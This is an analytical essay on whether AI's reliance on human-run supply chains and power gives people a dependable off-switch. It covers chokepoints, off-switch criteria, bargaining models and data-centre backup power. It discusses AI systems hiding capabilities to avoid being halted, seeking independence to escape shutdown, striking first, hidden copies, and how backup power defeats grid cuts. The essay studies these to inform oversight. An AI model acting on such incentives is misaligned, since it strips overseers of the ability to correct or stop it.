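# Does AI's dependence on human-run supply chains give humanity a reliable off-switch?

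## What AI systems need from people, and what counts as a reliable off-switch

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and the most capable of them run on specialised chips in large buildings called data centres. People design, make and deliver the chips, build the data centres, generate the electricity and replace the parts that break. Because AI depends on this work, some conclude that people can always stop it. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, made a brief version of this argument in response to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Scientific American reported that he asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI getting out of hand and then turn the computers off.

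An off-switch here means any way people can stop an AI system and keep it stopped, whether through software, power or supplies. Judging whether AI's dependence on people provides one requires knowing what AI needs and who supplies it.

### From quartz to a running model

To make the wafers for AI chips, manufacturers melt silicon in a crucible of fused quartz, draw out a single large crystal and slice it. Impurities in the crucible can get into the silicon, so crucible makers want the purest quartz they can find. The purest natural quartz known, at 99.999% silica according to the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing*, is found around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, counts two companies producing it there and finds no economic substitute for most of its uses. CRU's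 *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* names the companies as Sibelco and The Quartz Corp. China announced large reserves of its own in April 2025, but in initial tests that quartz was slightly less pure than Spruce Pine's.

A chip factory, or fab, then prints circuits on the wafer with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print with it. In each machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin 60,000 times a second, turning each droplet into plasma that emits the light, as ASML's *Our business strategy* describes. Almost all materials absorb EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors of more than 100 layers, which ASML developed with the optics company ZEISS. ASML itself relies on more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025.

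American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates most of them. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Three firms make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, which is a bottleneck even in normal business. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reported in July that demand was straining TSMC's capacity and that Intel was offering a competing technology. Contract manufacturers do much of the remaining assembly. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) summarises Nvidia's 2026 filing, which names Hon Hai, Wistron and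 Fabrinet. Finally, a data-centre operator installs the servers, connects them to the grid, cools them, and loads a model.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated several stages of the supply chain are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A sole supplier scores 10,000, and a firm with 90% of a market contributes 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100. United States agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

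| Stage | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | 90%, five firms | not available |
| EUV machines | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 |
| AI chips | about 86%, one firm | not available |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | 92%, Taiwan | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, largest of three firms | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three firms | 1,410 |
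| Use of leading models | 19%, largest firm | about 1,150 |

The figure for Taiwan comes from a 2021 study and may be out of date, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Competition is strongest among the companies that offer models and weakest among those that make the hardware. Economists call a stage with so few suppliers that they can cut off everyone downstream a chokepoint. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern by extracting who supplies, funds or works with whom from over 13,000 public documents. Hardware was the most concentrated part of the network, and TSMC ranked furthest upstream among the larger suppliers. They counted reported relationships, not sales. Because they started their search from 36 model developers, their map has less detail on mines and machine makers.

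Akimitsu adds that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. Even doubling the price of an input worth a thousandth of a chip's cost would therefore hardly matter, but without that input nobody could make the chip at any price. Someone who wanted to stop AI by controlling such an input would have to withhold it altogether.

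No one controls the whole AI supply chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that American chip designers depend on Asian fabs, the fabs depend on foreign machines and materials, and the machine makers depend on specialised parts from elsewhere. Several companies could therefore break the chain, though none could run it alone. The people who could stop AI this way are employees of competing firms, living under different governments.

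### Training, inference and weights

The chips do two jobs, training and inference. In training, developers run huge amounts of text and other data through a model and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. The final weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

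Training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while inference takes about two per weight for each token the model reads or writes. For a model with a trillion weights and a training set of 20 trillion tokens, training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need some 3,800 years, so the developer spreads the work over 20,000 chips and finishes in about ten weeks. Running one copy requires enough memory to hold the weights, which is a thousand gigabytes at one byte per weight. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, five chips are enough, and a single server with eight has room to spare. A company with millions of users needs thousands of such servers because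 it runs very many copies at once.

This asymmetry already appeared in the best-known argument for controlling AI through its hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave four reasons why governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters are detectable, because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and measure their performance. And they come from the concentrated supply chain just described.

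But Sastry and his co-authors were mainly arguing for oversight of the *development* of powerful models, partly because they thought overseeing use would not be enough. They noted that a single copy runs on relatively little hardware, which makes it extremely hard to tell which computers are running it, and that thieves can steal the weights of private models. They did expect the most powerful models to keep needing data-centre hardware, at least to serve many users. The four properties therefore matter a lot when tens of thousands of chips work together, but much less when only eight do.

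### Stopping growth and stopping operation

"Turning AI off" can mean stopping chip production or cutting power to data centres. If chip production stops, the total stock of computing power stops growing, but the chips already in data centres keep working until they wear out, and their owners can use them to run old models or train new ones. If the power is cut, the models in the affected data centres stop running unless there is a backup supply.

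The chokepoints in the table mostly affect AI's growth. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an international agreement on AI, concludes that a halt to chip production is feasible because the world has only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects the supply chain to be fairly easy to monitor and hard to rebuild in secret, but notes that China is developing its own.

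Electricity, which AI systems need to run, has no such narrow point. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues for looking harder at power as a means of control, but concedes that it is less concentrated than chips because many places can generate it and a data centre can have its own plant on site. The stages where a few firms could act for everyone are far upstream, and a cut there takes a long time to reach a running model, while the points where a cut works at once, such as the power line into a building, number in the thousands and have many different owners.

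### Three claims about dependence

Arguments about AI's dependence on people tend to slide between three claims of different strength.

The weakest claim is that AI would suffer if people vanished. AI Impacts makes this case against a scenario from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a hostile AI kills everybody on Earth in the same second. It argues that such an AI would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and much of the knowledge behind chipmaking is in engineers' heads and passes on through apprenticeship. An AI might learn to do all of this work, but it would have to practise first or risk its survival on untested skills. AI Impacts also argues that people would notice an AI practising chipmaking more easily than one concealing its aims. This is a claim about deterrence and, as AI Impacts grants, applies only to a system with long-term goals. A commenter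 on the essay objected that AI Impacts overstates the difficulties because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's side.

A stronger claim is that people have leverage, meaning that they can gain something by withholding something else or threatening to. For example, a chipmaker might refuse to deliver chips until an AI developer accepts inspections. This works only if the other party cares about the loss and believes the threat.

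The strongest is that people can stop AI when they choose, which is what an off-switch amounts to.

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a powerful model and run it on a single server in a rented warehouse. The warehouse draws its power from the public grid. If all people disappeared, the grid would fail and the model would stop, so the deterrence claim is true of this system. Now suppose the authorities learn of the theft and want the model off. They don't know which warehouse it is in, and to be sure of reaching it they would have to black out every place it might be, hospitals included. The model depends on people completely, and the people who want to stop it can't. (They may have no leverage either, if the thieves don't care about anything the authorities could withhold.)

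Even if an AI system steals nothing, it can depend on people without giving them a reliable off-switch, because they may be happy to supply it. Live Science's opinion piece *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* observes that large numbers of people already spend their working days building server farms, chip plants and power sources for AI. The piece is satirical in tone, but the observation is fair, and AI's need for these people's work does not make them ready to refuse it.

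### Five tests for an off-switch

A reliable off-switch has to work when people need it, which takes much more than working in principle. To do so, it must meet five conditions.

- Reach: every copy of the system stops. This fails if copies have spread from data centres to other machines such as personal computers, where *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) expects shutdown to be much more difficult.
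- Speed: the system stops before the harm is done. This fails if a system becomes powerful faster than people can react, a danger that heads the list in the essay *Un-unpluggability*.
- Authority: someone may order the stop. This fails if the operator at the breaker has no right to cut a customer off and the official who wants it done has no power over the operator.
- Willingness: the people with authority do give the order. This fails if stopping the system would hurt them, their customers or their country more than they are prepared to bear.
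- Endurance: the system stays off. This fails if hidden copies start up again once people relax their guard, as Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns could happen after a loss of control, when human oversight has failed to constrain an autonomous AI system.

A switch that reliably stops one AI system may not stop another. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026) that a local cutoff is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a global one is almost impossible. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) likewise reports that very powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. Vermeer also doubted that people would use a switch, because the system's owner would lose money and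 competitive position.

People can become less willing to switch an AI system off as they come to depend on it. Once a bank or a hospital has built its work around such a system, it may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch it off but find the disruption too great to accept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this situation but does not treat it as inevitable, because fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed transitions all make an interruption less disruptive. *Un-unpluggability* adds that anything a shutdown would harm is valuable to somebody, who then has a reason to resist it, and asks who the "we" is that intends to pull the plug.

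A reliable off-switch has to pass all five tests together. If each test independently had a 90% chance of going well, the chance of all five going well would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In practice the tests aren't independent, and improving one can make another worse. Blacking out a whole region reaches copies that a search of individual buildings would miss, but it also cuts off the homes, water pumps and life-support machines on the same grid, so few officials would want to order it. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves the shutdown of power and production for the most serious class of incident and argues for making society better able to withstand such measures, partly because decision-makers are more likely to authorise them if they expect the damage to be manageable.

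## Theory: how much leverage dependence gives

No AI system today could keep a power station running or make its own chips. Some theorists argue that this dependence on people would deter an AI from killing everyone, because the AI would then fail too. Others ask what people could get in return for their work, and what would happen to them if AI no longer needed that work.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

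AI Impacts argues that dependence on human workers would deter an AI from killing everyone. Its essay starts by noting that making an opponent lose isn't the same as winning, because both sides can lose. Without people to run power plants and make processors, the AI would lose its electricity and eventually its hardware, since processors last only about five to seven years. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so before killing everyone it would have to test whether it could do people's work, and people would probably notice the tests. The essay describes killing everyone without such tests as murder-suicide.

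The claims about today's hardware are hard to dispute. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra expects AI to become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand itself without people, much sooner than Lee does. But even Cotra thinks AI systems would probably have to reach that point before they could drive humanity extinct.

The claim that an AI would spare people because it needs them is less secure. AI Impacts accepts that some humans have killed others along with themselves and that an AI might do the same. Dependence also deters an AI only if the AI takes it into account, and an AI might misjudge what it needs. If it wrecked much of the economy while seizing data centres, it could find out months later that nobody was left to repair them.

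People might also fail to recognise the tests as tests. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on the specialised work of chip factories, because automating it would be profitable. Nobody would be alarmed if an AI learned chipmaking in a factory at the owner's request. AI Impacts warns against inviting such demonstrations, for example by asking an AI to design self-replicating space probes, but a request to run a production line sounds much more ordinary.

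### Waiting, paying and taking what people offer

An AI that needed people would have better options than attacking them, the simplest of which is to wait. Companies are building data centres, robots and automated factories for their own reasons, so the AI's dependence may shrink even if it does nothing. But as Barnett (2024) points out in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a proposal to give AI systems legal rights, people could modify or shut down such an AI at any moment, which gives it a reason to seek independence sooner.

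An AI could also pay the workers it needs. AI Impacts considers whether it might enslave or persuade them, and argues that such a large and scattered workforce would be harder to win over than a small group. But an AI with money wouldn't have to persuade anyone to do anything unusual. Technicians at a power plant already work for wages, and few of them ask who uses the electricity. Cotra describes a halfway stage in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do physical jobs under an AI's direction. She raised the possibility that a thousand unskilled workers would be enough, whereas Lee thought it would take tens of millions and hoped they would refuse. If the AI supplies the expertise, each worker becomes easier to replace, and one worker's refusal matters less than a chip engineer's does now.

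Or people might simply give AI control. *Takeover Not Required*, part of a series that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes as the views of individual authors, argues that people connect the best AI they can get to whatever it improves, because this saves money or lives. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would therefore probably be running much of the economy already. In one example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. In another, a hospital goes from saving a hundred patients a week to saving two hundred after adopting AI. Removing the AI would then look like letting a hundred people die every week, even though the hospital's earlier results had once seemed acceptable.

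The essay concedes that people could physically shut everything down, but argues that we shouldn't expect them to. Its historical example is from 1931, when the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

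These are analogies, and some are weak. The trading example assumes that the AI already beats human traders reliably. Where mistakes are frequent or expensive, the firm that checks may well do better. The Edison tribute also involved no danger that a blackout would have averted. The essay's answer is that people would first have to agree that the danger was real, and that a disruptive shutdown would provoke organised opposition to the idea. More importantly, an AI that operates a power grid still needs the people who repair it. Handing over control makes stopping the AI more disruptive without making the AI any less dependent, so MIRI's essay is mainly an argument about whether people would be willing to stop it.

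None of these routes requires an AI far more intelligent than people, because a large number of copies might be enough. Suppose again that a model with a trillion weights is trained on 20,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The model needs about 2 × 10¹² operations to write one token, so after training the same chips could produce ten million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing ten tokens a second each. In practice the number would be lower, because inference usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. If each copy had the skills of a good engineer or trader, together they could earn money, look for security holes and find human accomplices to rent more servers.

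But a million copies on 20,000 chips are all in a building that inspectors can find. If people noticed in time and cut the power, only as many copies could keep running as hidden servers could support. At the same 50 copies per chip, one hidden server with eight chips supports about 400. Having many copies makes it easier for AI systems to earn money and prepare an escape, but they still need chips and electricity.

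Even after these replies, dependence still gives an AI with long-term goals a good reason not to kill everyone early on, but it doesn't give anyone a way to stop the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the future but may still be alive and prosperous. An AI that needs power-plant staff has a reason to keep them alive and working, but it could do that and still permanently disempower them.

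### A model of the bargain

If an AI needs people, it has a reason to offer them something. Mohseni (2026) asks how much in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. The paper treats all people as one party and all AI systems as another. The two parties divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials, with people getting a share x and the AI getting 1 − x. The model applies even without explicit negotiation, as long as each side's actions affect the other. The AI systems' "preferences" summarise what they reliably do, so the model does not assume that they have feelings.

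Five quantities matter most:

- κ, capability: how much the AI achieves towards its goal per unit of resources.
- θ, independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people. At θ = 0 it can do nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- x_h: the share that leaves people exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- x̄: the smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less, the AI's productivity drops to the fraction θ.
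- γ: the cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human help.

In Mohseni's calculations, people who hold a share x of resources get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people hold all the resources (x = 1) and s = 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, they get the same payoff with a quarter of the resources, because 4 × ¼ = 1. In general, the share that matches their pre-AI payoff is x_h = 1/s.

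Now take an AI that doesn't care about people at all and suppose they can't punish it, so γ = 0. With their help it produces κ(1 − x). If it takes everything and works alone, it produces κθ. It gains from a deal only if κ(1 − x) is greater than κθ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ. People gain only if x is greater than x_h, and they can go on working only if x is at least x̄. A share that meets all these conditions exists if and only if

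θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

This is the first part of Theorem 1. What people add to the AI's output must be worth more than the share they need, both to keep working and to be better off than before. This condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability κ because, in the model, the AI's gain from human help and what it can achieve alone grow in proportion as κ rises.

With s = 4 and x̄ = 0.1, the larger of the two required shares is x_h = 0.25, so exchange can protect people only while θ is below 0.75. Setting κ = 100 shows what happens as θ rises toward that limit.

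| Independence θ | AI's output alone | Most the AI would concede | People's payoff at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 85 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 95 | no deal | depends on what they keep without one |

At θ = 0.85, the AI still needs people's work enough to pay for it, but people are worse off than if the AI had never existed. At θ = 0.95, keeping people at work costs the AI more than they contribute, so it prefers to continue without them.

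The second part of Theorem 1 adds punishment. If a breakdown brings the AI a punishment of γ, the AI is left with κ(θ − γ), and it will accept any share for people from x̄ up to 1 − θ + γ. The effects of dependence and punishment therefore add. At θ = 0.9, dependence alone gives people only 0.1, but with γ = 0.2 the total is 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 they need. At θ = 1, dependence gives people nothing, so γ has to exceed 0.25.

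A perfect off-switch would be the extreme case γ = θ, in which a breakdown leaves the AI with nothing, so it would accept almost any division. For leverage to work against a fully independent AI in this example, people would need to be able to destroy only a little over a quarter of its potential output. But γ is a fraction of that potential output, so it shrinks as the AI grows if the amount people can destroy stays the same. If people can destroy 30 units of output, γ is 0.3 against an AI that could produce 100 units and 0.03 against one that could produce 1,000. Mohseni adds that a relationship resting on punishment alone isn't mutually beneficial, since the AI would do better without people. Such an AI would have a strong reason to remove people's ability to punish it.

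### Needing people does not mean treating them well

Theorem 1 gives the conditions under which a good deal is possible. Whether people get one depends on bargaining power, which in the model stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. Each side also has a fallback, which is what it would have without a deal. With equal power, the two sides reach the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks (the Nash bargaining solution). Unequal power shifts the division in favour of the stronger side.

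Suppose a breakdown would leave people with half of what they had before AI, a payoff of 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power has to offer them only the larger of that payoff and the payoff at x̄, which is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.33. They therefore end up with about half of what they had before AI. This holds even at θ = 0, when the AI can produce nothing without them. People could ruin the AI by refusing to cooperate, but they would suffer too, and the more patient side can hold out longer.

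Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but an uncaring AI agreed to one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. Mohseni also followed a path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together with people's losses from a breakdown. Exchange stopped protecting people when θ was about 0.34, although a deal that benefited both sides remained possible until θ reached 0.67. Measuring how much AI still needs people would therefore give a late warning.

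### Suppliers who compete lose their leverage

Theorem 8 drops the assumption that people act as one party. Suppose two regions can supply the same essential mineral, and each has a fallback payoff of 0.32 if it sells nothing. If one region asks for 0.60, the other can win the whole contract by asking for 0.59, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches 0.32. Both regions are then worse off than before AI, however badly the AI needs the mineral. If their fallbacks differ, the winner gets at most the higher of the two.

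Competition between suppliers also weakens a refusal to supply. If one region stops selling to force a shutdown, the other gets all the business. Suppliers keep their leverage only if they act together or if one of them has no rival, like ASML in EUV machines. By contrast, competition among AI systems for human help raises the share people get, but never above 1 − θ, because no AI will pay more for help than the help is worth.

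A chokepoint also protects only those who control it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a group making up 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI gives no weight to people's payoff. Everyone else is worse off than before AI at θ = 0.5 unless the AI's alignment with people, α, is at least 0.81, where α is the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI gives to people's payoff compared with its own goal. The gap arises because the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power than the controlling group and more to lose from a breakdown. With equal terms, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5, but competition between suppliers is a good reason to expect unequal terms.

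### Halt now, or bargain later from weakness

The AI's growing independence creates a problem even if everyone foresees it. Suppose today's arrangement gives people a payoff of 0.80. A more advanced AI would make resources ten times as productive in human hands as they were before AI, so a share of 0.3 would give people 0.95 and still leave the AI far more than it has now. But once the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it can give people just enough to keep them working. If that share, x̄, is then 0.05, their payoff is 0.39. The AI can promise the larger share today, but nothing will make it keep the promise later. People who foresee this will stop the development while they can, and both sides will miss out on the gain.

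Theorem 5 states the general result that people halt whenever the later bargain would leave them worse off than halting. The more independent and powerful the future AI would be, the stronger their reason to halt. If the AI could bind itself to future terms, people would halt only when no such deal could benefit both sides. Political scientists describe the same problem in war, where a declining state may attack because its rising rival can't credibly promise restraint.

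Wasteful halts can still happen when an AI cares somewhat about people. In Mohseni's numerical example, where α measures how much the AI cares, they occurred in 65% of the possible futures with an uncaring AI, 86% with α = 0.8 and 43% with α = 0.99. They disappeared only once α passed about 0.995. Moderate care makes halting more common because it improves the present arrangement, which gives people more to protect.

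The theorem assumes that people can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI if they want to, and that they decide as one. For a real off-switch, both assumptions are in doubt. Halting the transition also leaves existing systems running, so it is more like stopping chip production than cutting the power to a data centre.

The ability to stop an AI can also give it a reason to fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AI or act against it first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The outcome depends on Δ, the value of confrontation to the AI minus the value of peace. If Δ is negative and people trust the AI, it does best by cooperating. If Δ is zero or more, people can't rely on its cooperation, and the paper finds that the only equilibrium is conflict. An AI that expects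 people to move against it soon has less to lose by fighting, which raises Δ. A switch that is certain to work keeps Δ low because the AI can't win. A switch that people might use but might not work is more dangerous, because it gives the AI a motive to strike first and a chance of success.

### Halting in time requires knowing when

If people plan to halt an AI once it becomes too capable, they need to know how capable it is. Theorem 6 shows how such a plan can give the AI a reason to hide its ability. Suppose that people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell whether its goals are safe. Suppose also that being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI, that hiding its ability lowers its payoff by 20, and that tests expose the deception 30% of the time. Hiding then has an average payoff of 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50, while an honest result has a payoff of 0,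 so the AI hides its ability.

A well-meaning AI also hides its abilities, since it too values continuing to operate and may expect to do people good. We can then infer little about an AI's ability from a poor test result, and an AI caught hiding is no more likely to have bad goals than any other highly capable AI. Mohseni notes that researchers can already make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, but this doesn't show that a model would choose to do so for the reasons in the theorem.

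If highly capable AIs are common enough, people do better to halt even those that score badly, so capable AIs can no longer all hide successfully. Better detection also removes the incentive to hide. In the example, an AI no longer gains by hiding once tests expose it more than 80% of the time. Mohseni concludes that capability shouldn't be the only trigger for a halt, and that people should also track how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still comes from humans.

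### How much rests on the assumptions

In the model, once AI no longer needs people, only nearly perfect alignment will keep them as well off as before. At θ = 1, Theorem 3 requires α to be at least κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63). With x_h = 0.25, that is 0.80 for κ = 10 and 0.997 for κ = 1,000. The requirement rises with κ because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal with every unit of resources it leaves to people. If the AI has learned to care about something that only roughly tracks human welfare, its effective alignment is lower than it appears.

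This depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that the AI values extra resources more as it becomes more capable, without limit. The result would differ if the AI could finish its goal, or if the goal mattered no more to it as its abilities grew. Among parameter combinations where independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all high, the median α required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. Theorem 1, however, doesn't need the assumption. An AI with modest goals that neither gains from people nor fears them still has no reason *within the bargain* to leave them anything.

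Treating AI as one party could mislead in either direction. Rival AI systems might expose one another's misconduct or help people shut a rival down, but rivalry also favors the systems that keep the most for themselves. Suppose aligned systems leave people 25% of their resources, and selfish systems leave nothing but lose half their resources whenever monitors catch them. If monitors catch 40% of the selfish systems, their expected loss is 20%, which is less than the aligned systems give up, so the selfish systems spread (Theorem 7). If monitors catch 60%, the expected loss is 30% and the selfish systems die out. When the monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, monitoring works only while selfish systems are rare, which at the 60% rate means less than about a sixth of the population. Even if all the AI systems cared about people, each would prefer that the others give up the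 resources people need. One well-aligned AI therefore wouldn't be enough, although this result depends on systems that keep more resources growing faster, and developers could prevent that by choosing which systems to copy.

If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with its owners rather than with the AI, and α measures how much those owners care about everyone else.

Mohseni also assumes, without trying to prove it, that independence rises with capability. Independence would come from AI that can do all human work and robots that take over the supply chain for computing. Neither follows automatically from better software, and new kinds of work for people might keep appearing. If θ stayed at 0.6, a deal would remain possible indefinitely in the example above, though bargaining power could still prevent it. Growth also helps. If AI made resources 20 times as productive in human hands, x_h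 would fall to 0.05 and exchange could protect people until θ reached 0.9, when the AI would no longer find their work worth paying for.

A more important limitation for an off-switch is that θ is a single number that leaves out time. When people stop contributing, output in the model drops at once to the fraction θ and stays there. A real data centre might still run normally a week after its suppliers walked out, badly after a year and not at all after ten. The model represents an AI that would fail in an hour the same way as one that would fail in a decade, although only the first would give people a usable switch in an emergency.

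### An AI that does not need people

In the discussion under his essay, Barnett takes a more hopeful view of full independence. He argues that as people become less important to the economy, AI systems will find it easier to harm them but will also have less reason to. He compares people's future position with that of hunter-gatherers today, who almost never interfere with anyone else's plans. Others might have reason to fight hunter-gatherers if they ran the world's major governments. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues more broadly, partly from examples in nature, that powerful agents with conflicting goals very often settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference.

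Wild animals are a less comforting comparison, because people destroy their habitats without bearing them any ill will. Barnett gives three reasons to expect better for humans. Humans can negotiate and make agreements, which animals can't. AI systems might adopt norms against harming weaker parties, since each of them could one day be the weaker party. And people might enhance their abilities enough to keep up. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in the same discussion that norms hold among humans because nearly all of them care about doing what others approve of, and that nobody should count on AI systems sharing this trait. He also objected that a peaceful bargain can amount to extortion. If an AI could gain by harming people, it might accept payment for not doing so, and it would demand more as people had less to offer and a fight became less risky for it.

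Barnett answered that even then people would be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. That doesn't follow in Mohseni's model, where an AI with θ = 0.85 could greatly increase total output while leaving people with less than they started with (see the table above). With more wealth, keeping people would take a smaller share of resources, but that wouldn't give an uncaring AI a reason to keep them. Unequal partnerships in nature also have a mixed record. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that normally supply energy, after acquiring another way to do their essential work. Most of the horses and mules in the United States likewise disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

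The two do agree that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, people lose nothing when the bargain ends. The outcome then depends on whether the AI will want what people have. It could harm them without starting a war, simply by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Legal rights for people might prevent this, but only if someone enforces them. If people no longer can, enforcement depends on another AI or on restraints built into the AI itself, so people are again relying on AI alignment.

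Even an AI that left people rich and undisturbed might not let them keep an off-switch. Theorem 11 assumes that people value both consumption and the ability to correct the AI, and that the AI's goals are limited. Let c be the weight people place on control, ρ the chance that they use full control to correct the AI, and g how well the AI's goal is doing, from 0 to 1. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people end up better off than before only if α, how much the AI cares about them, is at least ρg / (ρg + c). With c = 0.2, g = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.67. If ρ rises to 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.78, because the AI has to care more about people to leave them with control they are more likely to use.

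## Engineering evidence: how long AI runs when a supply stops

Engineering records help show how long AI systems keep running once a supply stops, which Mohseni's model leaves out. Nearly all of them come from accidents and ordinary wear, so we learn more from them about how long a data centre runs by default than about how long it would last against someone determined to stop it.

### Grid power and batteries

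Servers can crash if their voltage drops for a fraction of a second, so data centres feed them through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). It usually contains batteries and takes over instantly when the grid voltage dips. *Incident Review*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, explains that the batteries only need to power the servers through a brief disturbance or, in a full outage, until a backup generator starts. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, whose momentum keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

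Two accidents in Northern Virginia, where data centres are densely packed, triggered these systems on a large scale. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which caused the local voltage to drop six times in 82 seconds. Each time, it fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds. Demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts (MW), more than a large nuclear reactor supplies.

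All of that demand came from data centres, and no utility had disconnected them. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate connections at 25 to 30 substations. Many of the sites had controls that count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch the site to its own power until somebody switches it back by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and didn't return for hours.

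The second accident came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when an overheated conductor pulled out of its fitting on another line. Early accounts, such as Owens's, put the loss at more than 3,000 MW. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, later put it at about 3,800 MW, the largest such event it has experienced. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW left the grid first. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused a further 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion, that the data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

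*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in Virginia in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. Opening a breaker to stop an AI would trigger the same transfer to backup power, and the AI would keep running. The paper calls a grid cut a weak backstop at best, which is sound for the first few hours, but neither event lasted long enough to show what happens when fuel runs low. A grid operator's meters also measure only how much power a site draws from the grid, so they can't confirm that every server kept working.

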